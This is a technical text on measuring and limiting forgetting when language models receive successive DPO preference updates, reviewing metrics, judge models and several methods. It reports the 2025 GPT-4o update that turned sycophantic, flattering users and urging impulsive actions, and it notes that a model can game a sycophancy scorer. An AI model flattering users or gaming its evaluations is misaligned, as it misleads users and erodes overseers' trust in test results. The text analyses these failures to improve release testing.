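Learning accuracy can't show whether a low score comes from a hard task or from a training method that limits learning. To separate the two, Chaudhry and colleagues measure intransigence, $a_k^*-a_{k,k}$, which is the accuracy on the newest task of a model trained on all the data together minus that of the sequentially trained model. Intransigence was 0.061 for the film-review task in the experiment described earlier. Chaudhry and colleagues note that heavy regularisation reduces forgetting but increases intransigence. Measuring it requires a full joint training run, so they allow an approximation when that takes too much compute.

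The empty cells of the table are also worth filling in, along with a row for the starting model, because they show side effects on behaviour the model has not yet been trained on, such as the fall in helpfulness after training on harmlessness alone. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use some of these cells to calculate forward transfer, which compares the score on a task just before training on it with the score of an untrained network. Wang and colleagues define forward transfer as the score just after training on a task minus the score of a separate model trained only on that task, so a paper's figures for forward transfer are hard to interpret without its formula.

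### Margins need a fixed reference

With preference data, a developer can also test a model without generating any text. For a stored pair of responses, the log-probability gap

$$g_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

is positive when the model makes the winning response more probable than the losing one. The reward margin is the change in this gap relative to a reference model, $\beta\,(g_\theta-g_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the same quantity that appears inside the DPO loss.

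Sequential DPO changes the reference model at each update, because penalising distance from the original model would pull the policy back towards its state before the earlier updates. But a changing reference makes measurements misleading, because every margin returns to zero at the start of each stage. The table shows two invented pairs with $\beta=1$.

| | Starting model | After update 1 | After update 2 |
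|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A: log-probability gap | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Margin against the starting model | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Margin against the previous version | | 4 | −1 |
| Pair B: log-probability gap | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Margin against the starting model | 0 | −5 | −4 |
| Margin against the previous version | | −5 | 1 |

After the second update, pair A has a negative margin against the moving reference, although the model has kept three quarters of its gain on that pair. Pair B has a positive margin, although the model is much worse on it than at the start. Bhandari and colleagues therefore trained against the previous version but always evaluated against the original model.

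They also report relative preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin, counting ties as half:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf 1[r_i>0]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[r_i=0]\Big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the margin of pair $i$. Comparing the reference model with itself gives a margin of zero on every pair and a score of exactly 50%, so 50% is neutral. The measure counts the direction of movement, not whether the model now ranks the pair correctly. A gap that goes from −5 to −1 counts as a success even though the model still favours the losing response. Pair B counts as a failure after the second update even though its gap is positive. It makes sense to report the plain share of positive gaps as well.

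The average margin and accuracy can move in opposite directions, because a few large gains can raise the average while many other pairs get slightly worse. In one of Bhandari and colleagues' runs, the helpfulness margin rose from 0.622 to 1.230 after training on harmlessness, while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%.

A growing margin isn't always a good sign either. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the DPO loss rewards a wider margin without limit, which drives the policy towards certainty and weakens the KL penalty. The margin can also grow while the model becomes less likely to write the good response, because it depends only on a difference. If the winning response's log-probability falls by 2 and the losing response's falls by 6, the gap widens by 4. Logging the winning response's probability separately would reveal the drop.

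### Finding which pairs changed

To see where losses occur, Bhandari and colleagues follow each pair from one stage to the next. They use a pair-level margin that has no reference model and averages over tokens, so that a long response is not at a disadvantage because of its length:

$$m_i=\frac{1}{|y_{w,i}|}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)-\frac{1}{|y_{l,i}|}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)$$

They sort the pairs by their margins before the update, split them into four equal groups and calculate the average change in each. Eight invented pairs show why this is useful:

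| Quartile | Margins before | Margins after | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.4, −0.1 | −0.1, 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Second | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Third | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0 |
| Highest | 0.9, 1.2 | 0.5, 0.6 | −0.5 |

The model has lost about half of its margin on the pairs where it was most confident, but the overall average doesn't show this because it is 0.35 both before and after. If those pairs are refusals of dangerous requests, the loss matters much more than the gains elsewhere.

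Some of this pattern could be an artefact of the sorting. Pairs with unusually high margins at one stage will tend to have less extreme margins at the next, whatever the new data contains. Sorting by the starting model's margins and checking whether the pattern remains would help separate this effect from real forgetting.

### Preference models as judges

A model can rank stored responses well and still write bad ones, so a developer also has to score newly generated text. Human ratings take time and money, so researchers often use a preference model instead.

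Zhang and colleagues used a different judge for each of their three tasks. A Stanford preference model called SteamSHP scored answers to questions, a reward model scored summaries, and a sentiment classifier scored film reviews for positivity. A gain of 0.02 in positivity may not be worth the same as a gain of 0.02 in helpfulness, but average accuracy counts them equally.

The judges also make mistakes. The documentation for the version used, *SteamSHP flan t5 xl*, gives an average accuracy of 72.8% at predicting which response people preferred. Suppose a judge picks the truly better response 73% of the time and errs at random, and an updated model is truly better than the old one on 60% of prompts. The judge will pick the update on only about 55% of them (0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27). More prompts can make up for random errors. The update's lead over 50% exceeds two standard errors at about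 470 prompts, compared with 100 for a perfect judge. Extra prompts don't correct a consistent bias, such as one toward long answers.

Bias is harder to notice when the judge learned from the same source as the test. SteamSHP was trained on Stanford Human Preferences and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues used it to score models trained and tested on those datasets. The judge should be at its most accurate on these familiar kinds of prompt. But if a dataset's labellers tended to reward a confident tone, both the policy and the judge can learn that preference, and the score will rise. A higher score is therefore reasonable evidence that the policy learned the dataset's preferences, but weaker evidence that other people would like the answers, even if the judge never saw the test prompts.

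A judge may also not measure the intended quality. The documentation for a smaller version, *SteamSHP-Large*, warns that the model predicts helpfulness, not harmlessness, and that developers should not use it to detect toxicity or make ethical judgments. Zhang and colleagues' question-answering task calls for helpful and harmless answers, so this judge could fail to detect answers becoming more harmful.

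OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a good way to check a grading model. People independently assessed factual claims that the model had marked, and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI's researchers then examined the disagreements and found that the model tended to catch more factual errors than the people did. They could not have determined which side was wrong from the agreement rate alone.

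Judge models also become outdated. A judge trained on last year's preferences will give lower scores to a model that has correctly learned this year's. The developer can replace the judge, but then has to rescore the old versions with the new one so that all the scores in the table are on the same scale.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its account in a short post on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

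The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

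Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, which cover maths, coding, chat performance and personality. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, yet none of its release tests tracked it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

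The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The most direct way to catch the problem would have been to score the old and new versions on a fixed set of prompts in which users describe a bad plan or a false belief. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had a reason to write such a test beforehand. Stored pairs of responses could also have helped catch it. If each pair had an honest response as the winner and a flattering one as the loser, a relative preference accuracy below 50%, with the previous release as the reference, would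 have been a warning.

Scoring the new model's responses separately with each reward signal might also have helped. If the main signal had fallen while the combined reward rose, the developers would have had a measurement to consider alongside the testers' unease. OpenAI has not published these scores, so we don't know how clear the warning would have been.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would have measured the same user approval, only more precisely. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test therefore shared a source with the training signal, as SteamSHP did with the data it judged.

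An average over all the tests could have hidden the problem even with a sycophancy test included. If one score out of ten falls by 0.30 and the other nine rise by 0.04, the average goes up slightly. Before training, a developer can guard against this by setting the largest drop it will accept in the score for each behaviour. It also helps to agree in advance on what to do if testers dislike a model that scores well.

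After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. On a sycophancy test in the GPT-5 system card, published that August, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main non-reasoning model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to do well on a particular scorer without becoming less sycophantic, so the offline result needs other supporting evidence. Early measurements on real traffic provide some, as sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with GPT-4o.

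In its May post, OpenAI also mentioned research on emotional reliance that was not yet part of its release process. That October, the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental-health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad responses.

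## Continuing DPO from the last checkpoint

The simplest incremental update is to carry on with DPO. The developer loads the model from the last update, freezes a copy of it as the reference policy and trains on the new pairs alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\mathbb{E}_{D_t}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

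This needs no old data, and the cost of an update depends only on the number of new pairs.

Each update has a new reference, so every margin resets to zero when the update starts. This affects training as well as measurement, because DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero, even for pairs the model already ranks correctly. Suppose earlier training gave a new pair a margin of 4 over the original model. With the original model as the reference, the pair's weight would be 0.02 and training would almost ignore it. With the last checkpoint as the reference, the pair starts with a weight of 0.5, the same as every other pair.

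Errors can also build up. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that a policy distorted by noisy preferences becomes the next reference. The KL penalty then helps preserve the distortion. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), repeating DPO from the previous cycle's model strongly amplified a trait called "bliss" but barely increased misalignment. Restarting Qwen3-4B-Instruct from the initial model each cycle produced no amplification. But restarting also discards the earlier updates, so it is of little use to a developer who no longer has the old data.

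Some methods compromise between keeping the reference fixed and replacing it at each update. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) blends a little of the current policy into the reference at every training step or replaces the reference after a set number of steps. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces it only when the policy has drifted past a KL threshold. The reasoning is that an old reference makes the gradients noisy, while frequent replacement keeps changing the objective. Neither approach brings old prompts back into training.

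Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, changed the objective itself so that the old reward still counts during the second update:

$$\pi_2^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_1(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\alpha R_1(x,y)+R_2(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives plain sequential DPO. With a positive $\alpha$, training gives more weight to new pairs whose winner also scores higher under the old reward, and less to the others. If the winner scores 2 points higher and $\alpha=0.5$, the pair's starting weight is 0.73. If it scores 2 points lower, the weight is 0.27.

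They trained Llama 2 models on pairs that people had ranked separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Against plain sequential DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model won about 80% of helpfulness comparisons but only about 41% of harmlessness comparisons. The 13-billion-parameter model won 82% for helpfulness and 54–58% for harmlessness. The extra term acts only on the new pairs, so it doesn't directly protect responses to old prompts that are missing from them.

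### Eight runs with four pairs of objectives

Bhandari and colleagues give the most detailed account of what plain sequential DPO does. They took four preference datasets, chose two objectives from each and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them in both orders. Each stage was one pass over the data with $\beta=0.3$ and a LoRA adapter with about 1% as many parameters as the model.

The table shows how well each model kept its first objective through the second stage. Margins and accuracies are relative to the original model.

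| Dataset and order | First objective: margin | First objective: accuracy | Second objective: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 83.9% |
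| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction-following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 87.9% |

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, shows the clearest forgetting. The model lost 24% of its harmlessness margin in one order and 69% of its helpfulness margin in the other. Both objectives stayed above neutral, so the forgetting was partial. Training on harmlessness first gave final scores about 2 points higher on both objectives, but with 1,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and each order was run only once.

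The model retained harmlessness much better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. Such pairs are easy to learn, and the harmlessness margin reached 14.07 after the first stage and rose further during later helpfulness training. The two objectives seem more compatible in this dataset than in HH-RLHF, since training on helpfulness alone raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%. The model retained helpfulness less well in the reverse order, the run mentioned earlier in which accuracy fell while the margin rose.

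On UltraFeedback, both objectives improved in both training orders. Resetting the reference probably explains much of the growth in margins. After training on instruction-following, the average honesty margin was already 7.47. With the original model as the reference, a pair with that margin would have had a weight below 0.001, but the new reference restored the weight to 0.5. The second stage then raised the honesty margin to 13.57 but accuracy by less than 2 points, so it seems to have mostly widened margins on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

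Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how the objectives relate, how strong their training signals are and which comes first. The results fit this, but the amount of training also differed between datasets. Each UltraFeedback stage had 875 optimiser steps, compared with about 281 for HH-RLHF and 58–69 for HelpSteer2, all at the same peak learning rate. The study also did not train a model on both objectives at once, so some of the loss on HH-RLHF may reflect a trade-off that joint training would also face.

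### Which pairs lost ground

The next table shows the average change in per-token margin during the second stage for each quartile of the first objective's pairs. Positive numbers are gains.

| First objective, then second | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
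| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |
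| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction-following | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

The largest changes are usually in the quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident, but they go in both directions. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training did the most damage to these pairs in the helpfulness data, while on UltraFeedback these pairs gained the most.

The sorting effect described earlier could explain the whole pattern for coherence and part of the fall in helpfulness on HH-RLHF. It can't explain the gains among confident pairs on PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, because it lowers high margins.

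Whether performance on verbosity appears to improve or decline also depends on the measure. After coherence training, 60.9% of verbosity pairs had a higher per-token margin, even though the reward margin and relative accuracy for verbosity both fell. Only the per-token margin corrects for length, so it can disagree with the other two when one response is much longer than the other, which is especially likely in verbosity pairs.

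### What the near-orthogonal gradients show

In all eight runs, Bhandari and colleagues found the nearly orthogonal gradients described earlier. For one small gradient step, the effect on the old loss is approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}}\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}},\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}\rangle$$

Gradients at right angles should therefore leave the old loss almost unchanged, which counts against direct conflict as the cause of forgetting.

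But this measurement can distinguish little, because the average cosine was near zero both when training produced a large gain and when it produced a large loss. In the UltraFeedback runs, it was +0.004 while honesty training added 6.9 to the instruction-following margin. On HH-RLHF, it was −0.007 while harmlessness training removed most of the helpfulness margin. Small effects can add up over hundreds of steps, and the old gradient came from one fixed batch that may not represent the objective well.

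As a control, the experimenters could have compared two batches from the same objective to learn what cosine to expect when there is no conflict. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and in a space of 84 million parameters even two helpfulness batches might have a cosine close to zero.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the second stage's movement with the adapter left by the first and found these nearly orthogonal too, but this result adds very little. LoRA starts one of its two matrices at random values, and with the usual software defaults those values alone would give this adapter a norm of about 48.9. The reported norms after the first stage are between 48.8 and 49.4. The comparison was therefore mostly with random numbers, and almost any update is nearly orthogonal to a random direction in so many dimensions.

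Even truly orthogonal updates can interfere, because the formula above ignores curvature. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) restrict new preference updates to directions that had little effect on earlier behaviour. They note that a direction with almost no effect can start to matter once training enlarges it, so their method tests in advance how many directions it can enlarge before the reward on safety prompts shifts by more than a set tolerance. Their theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it limits how far a safety score can rise but not how far it can fall.

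### LifeAlign's loss

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, keep the basic procedure but change the loss, add replay and edit each update before merging it into the model. The loss aims to spend less effort on pairs that the model already ranks well. With $r$ for the DPO margin, including the factor $\beta$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FPO}}=-(1-\sigma(r))^2\log\sigma(r)$$

The squared factor gates the ordinary DPO loss and shrinks as the margin grows. The gate is close to 1 only when the ranking is badly wrong, falling from 0.96 at $r=-4$ to 0.25 at $r=0$. Li and colleagues write that it "remains close to 1" when $r\le 0$, which would make the loss nearly identical to DPO on new or badly ranked pairs, but this holds only for the badly ranked pairs.

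The gradient is a better guide to what training will do. Writing $p=\sigma(r)$ and differentiating both losses, the ratio of the new gradient to DPO's is

$$(1-p)\,\big(1-p-2p\log p\big)$$

| Margin $r$ | Gate | DPO gradient (size) | LifeAlign gradient (size) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

The gradient is larger than the gate alone would make it because raising the margin also lowers the gate, which further reduces the loss. LifeAlign's gradient is larger than DPO's when the margin is below about −0.86. At a margin of zero it is 60% as large as DPO's, and at 2 it is almost zero.

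How well this protects old behaviour depends on the reference. If the reference is the last checkpoint, old and new pairs all start at $r=0$, so the loss initially weights them equally. Old pairs that the model already ranks well get less weight from the start only if the reference predates the training on them. Li and colleagues call the reference "unadapted", which suggests an earlier model, but they don't specify which.

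### Replay, filtering and merging

The replay buffer holds a random 20% of the data from each completed task. It has a fixed size and drops its oldest examples when full, so after enough tasks it would contain no examples from the first ones.

After training on a task, LifeAlign first filters the adapter's changes to remove noise. It uses singular value decomposition to break each matrix of changes into separate directions, each with a size called its singular value. It then keeps the largest directions until they account for at least 90% of the total squared size. For example, if the singular values are 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, their squares add up to 35.25. The first direction accounts for 71% of that total and the first two for 96%, so the filter keeps two and discards the rest. This could remove useful changes, since a small direction may hold a correction that matters for only a few prompts.

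The next step compares the filtered update $u$ with the updates from earlier tasks. LifeAlign flattens each earlier update into a long vector and finds the space that these vectors span. It then splits $u$ into a part inside that space, $u_{\parallel}$, and a part at right angles to it, $u_{\perp}$. The second part stays whole and the first shrinks:

$$u'=u_{\perp}+\lambda u_{\parallel},\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

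Suppose the only earlier update is in the direction (1, 0) and the new one is (−2, 3). The new update's first coordinate works against the earlier update, so LifeAlign halves it, giving (−1, 3). Li and colleagues call this overlapping part a conflict, but LifeAlign would also halve it if it reinforced the earlier update, so (2, 3) would become (1, 3). If updates for different tasks are usually almost orthogonal, there is little overlap to reduce.

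Finally, LifeAlign adds the edited update to the model's parameters and stores a copy for comparison with later ones.

### What the ablations found

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six tasks in order: instruction-following, similarity to human answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. They then removed parts of the method. The scores below, converted to percentages, come from a DeepSeek model that judged each answer against a reference answer. The last column is calculated with the formula that relates average accuracy, learning accuracy and backward transfer.

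| Version | Backward transfer | Final average | Average just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the new loss nor the edited updates | −7.02 | 49.11 | 54.96 |
| New loss only | −4.47 | 51.83 | 55.56 |
| Edited updates only | −0.01 | 55.63 | 55.64 |
| Both | +1.31 | 57.42 | 56.33 |

Editing the updates prevented more forgetting than the new loss did, and combining the two worked best. All four versions learned the tasks about equally well at first (last column), so the better retention did not come from learning less. Scores for word overlap with the reference answers show the same pattern.

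LifeAlign's ablation removes the filter and the projection together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The ablated version probably still used replay, because its final average was almost the same as a standard replay method's and well above the 39.7 for plain sequential training. The ablation therefore also doesn't show how much LifeAlign would retain without old examples.

A separate test of their settings gives some evidence that the filter and the projection each contribute. Scores peaked when the filter kept 90% of the squared size and when $\lambda$ was 0.5. They were lower when the filter kept everything, which switches it off, and when $\lambda=1$, which switches the projection off. Li and colleagues suggest that a high $\lambda$ does worse because it constrains new learning, but this is backwards, since a higher $\lambda$ in their formula lets more of the new update through.

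Forgetting remained small with the task order reversed (backward transfer of +0.51) or with a Mistral model (−1.74). Every task began with three passes of supervised fine-tuning, at 20 times the learning rate of the DPO stage. The results therefore reflect both stages, and DPO may have done a fairly small share of the learning.

### φ-DPO and the role of β

Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *φ-DPO*, use the pairwise loss itself as the protection against forgetting. They work with models that answer questions about images. The last model is the reference, and each pair contrasts a "retained" answer with a "forgotten" one. Training adds the pairwise loss to an ordinary supervised loss:

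$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the probability that DPO gives to the correct ranking. With $\gamma=2$, the second term has the same form as LifeAlign's loss. Truong and colleagues chose it for a different reason, which was to stop common topics in an unbalanced dataset from dominating the gradients.

The labels "retained" and "forgotten" are somewhat misleading. The preferred answer is the correct answer to a question from the current task, and the other is a plausible but flawed answer written by a language model. Neither answer comes from an earlier task or shows what the model used to output.

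In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model learned five subjects in turn: remote sensing, medicine, autonomous driving, science and finance. The comparison method was knowledge distillation, which penalises the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge distillation | 71.37% | 69.21% | −2.71 |
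| DPO ($\gamma=0$) | 72.80% | 71.74% | −1.33 |
| φ-DPO ($\gamma=2$) | 74.29% | 74.00% | −0.37 |

φ-DPO learned more and forgot less. Raising $\gamma$ to 5 brought backward transfer back to −1.29, so the weighting can go too far. Together with LifeAlign's ablation, this is decent evidence that reducing the push on well-ranked pairs helps retention. It is only indirect evidence about alignment, because the tests measured correct answers and not human preferences.

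The theory behind the method is less convincing. Truong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the KL divergence from the old model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t-1}\,\|\,\pi_t)\;\ge\;\frac{(\log 2-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}})^2}{C}$$

The DPO loss equals $\log 2$ when the new and old models are identical, so the bound implies that pushing the loss below that value forces them apart. This contradicts the paper's interpretation that a small loss keeps the new model close to the old one. A separate upper bound does limit the divergence, but it is loosest at the start, when the models are identical. These bounds don't explain the good retention, which is an experimental result.

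Their tests of $\beta$ are useful for any version of sequential DPO. At $\beta=0.01$, the model averaged 75.43% just after learning each subject but had a backward transfer of −2.66. At 0.1 the figures were 74.29% and −0.37, and at 0.5 they were 72.11% and −0.32. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore lowered the average by over 2 points and barely reduced forgetting.

### Two-stage DPO in the Thomson models

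*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger application. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, to legal, tax and news work. After realigning the model's values and training it further on domain documents, the company ran DPO in two stages before reinforcement learning. The first stage covered a broad mixture of tasks. The second started from the resulting checkpoint and taught the model to plan research, search databases and write reports based on what it found.

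Both stages used the same loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar\rho_\theta(x,y_w)-\bar\rho_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)+\alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(x,y_w)$$

Here $\bar\rho_\theta$ is the average change in log-probability per token relative to the reference. The second term raises the winning response's own probability, which guards against the problem noted earlier, where the margin widens while both responses become less likely. The term's strength, $\alpha_c$, varies by dataset in the first stage, and is high where there is a strict correct answer or format and low or zero where many good answers exist.

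Averaging over tokens changes the scale of $\beta$, so the $\beta$ of 5 and 10 that Chen, Parker and colleagues tried in their earlier work on the model's values can't be compared directly with the 0.3 in the Llama experiments. For two responses of 200 tokens each, a per-token $\beta$ of 5 is equivalent to 0.025 in the ordinary loss.

They protected against forgetting with several ordinary precautions. The first stage included rehearsal pairs on maths, science, safety, instruction-following and other languages, to restore abilities that earlier training had weakened. The second stage used a larger $\beta$, a lower learning rate and a single pass over the data. It ran for 67 steps, compared with 382 for the first. They also avoided a separate stage of supervised fine-tuning because they found it damaged general abilities faster than DPO did.

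After the first stage, scores rose by 9.1% for multilingual tasks, 5.1% for reasoning and 4.5% for safety and values, but fell by 2.9% for coding and 3.3% for writing. In the target domain, the largest gain was 5.6%, for summaries. Results depended heavily on the proportions of the different datasets, and the team searched for good proportions automatically. The best mixture for a small model was worse for the large one than a mixture chosen by hand, so a developer can't safely tune the proportions on a small model and reuse them on a large one.

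To check whether DPO had made the model's answers too narrow, they sampled several answers to each prompt and recorded the highest reward. On tasks held out from DPO, the model scored higher after both stages than before them, for every number of samples tested. If DPO had merely concentrated probability on a few safe answers, the advantage would probably have shrunk or reversed as the number of samples grew.

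That comparison covers both stages together, so it can't show how much the second stage reduced the gains from the first. The finished model scored 39.9 on coding, down from the original Qwen model's 43.9, and coding was the only area where the team reported mild forgetting. Reinforcement learning and the earlier document training could also have contributed to that loss.

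## Estimating the target policy from a few ranked responses

Sequential DPO raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, with no set stopping point. Continual optimal policy regularisation (COPR) instead calculates how probable each response should be after the update and trains the model to match. A few ranked responses are enough to calculate these targets, because the parts of the formula that can't be computed cancel out. Zhang and colleagues, who built their benchmarks for COPR, released the method in October 2023 as COPF (continual optimal policy fitting) and revised it several times before the 2025 publication.

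### How the partition function cancels

The starting point is the optimal policy given earlier, which is the previous policy reweighted by exp(reward/β):

$$\pi_t^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_t(x)}\,\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each target builds on $\pi_{t-1}$, the model that training actually produced, so if the first update falls short of its target, the second starts from where the first stopped.

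To remove $Z_t(x)$, Zhang and colleagues first split the reward into two parts:

$$r_t(x,y)=A_t(x,y)+\delta_t(x)$$

Here $\delta_t(x)$ is the expected reward for the prompt, which is the same for every response. The advantage $A_t(x,y)$ is how much better or worse a particular response is. Substituting this into the optimal policy and collecting everything that depends only on the prompt gives

$$\pi_t^*(y\mid x)=\underbrace{\frac{e^{\delta_t(x)/\beta}}{Z_t(x)}}_{c(x)}\;\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{A_t(x,y)/\beta}$$

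Now let $Y_x$ be the few responses that the dataset contains for this prompt. Divide each one's probability by their total:

$$P_t^*(y\mid Y_x)=\frac{c(x)\,\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{A_t(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'\in Y_x}c(x)\,\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,e^{A_t(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The factor $c(x)$ is in every term, so it cancels:

$$P_t^*(y\mid Y_x)=\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{A_t(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'\in Y_x}\pi_{t-1}(y'\mid x)\,e^{A_t(x,y')/\beta}}$$

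Zhang and colleagues call $P_t^*$ the sampling distribution of the optimal policy. The partition function and the expected reward no longer appear in its formula, so calculating it requires only each response's advantage and its probability under the previous model. Computing that probability takes one pass of the frozen model over the text.

The October 2023 version called this step a Monte Carlo estimate, which means estimating a quantity from random samples. The term fits loosely, because the calculation cancels the sum over all responses instead of estimating it, and uses whatever responses the dataset contains. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version, people or other models may have written these responses, so their original distribution is unknown.

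### One pair worked through

Suppose the previous model gives two responses relative probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and people prefer the less probable one. The preferred response has an advantage of +0.5 and the other has −0.5.

With $\beta=1$, the reweighted values are $0.3\times e^{0.5}=0.495$ and $0.7\times e^{-0.5}=0.425$. Dividing each by their sum gives targets of 0.54 and 0.46. With $\beta=0.1$, the exponents become 5 and −5, and the targets are 0.9999 and 0.0001.

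The effect is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Dividing the target for the winner by the target for the loser and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{P_t^*(y_w)}{P_t^*(y_l)}=\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{A_t(x,y_w)-A_t(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The target log-odds are the old log-odds plus the advantage gap divided by $\beta$. In the example, the old log-odds are −0.85 and the gap is 1. The target is therefore 0.15 with $\beta=1$, a probability of 0.54, and 9.15 with $\beta=0.1$.

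The limit applies to each update separately. If three updates in a row contain this preference and each reaches its target with $\beta=1$, the winner's relative probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54, 0.76 and then 0.90. This increase is justified if each batch brings independent evidence, but it would also happen if the same judgement appeared in all three.

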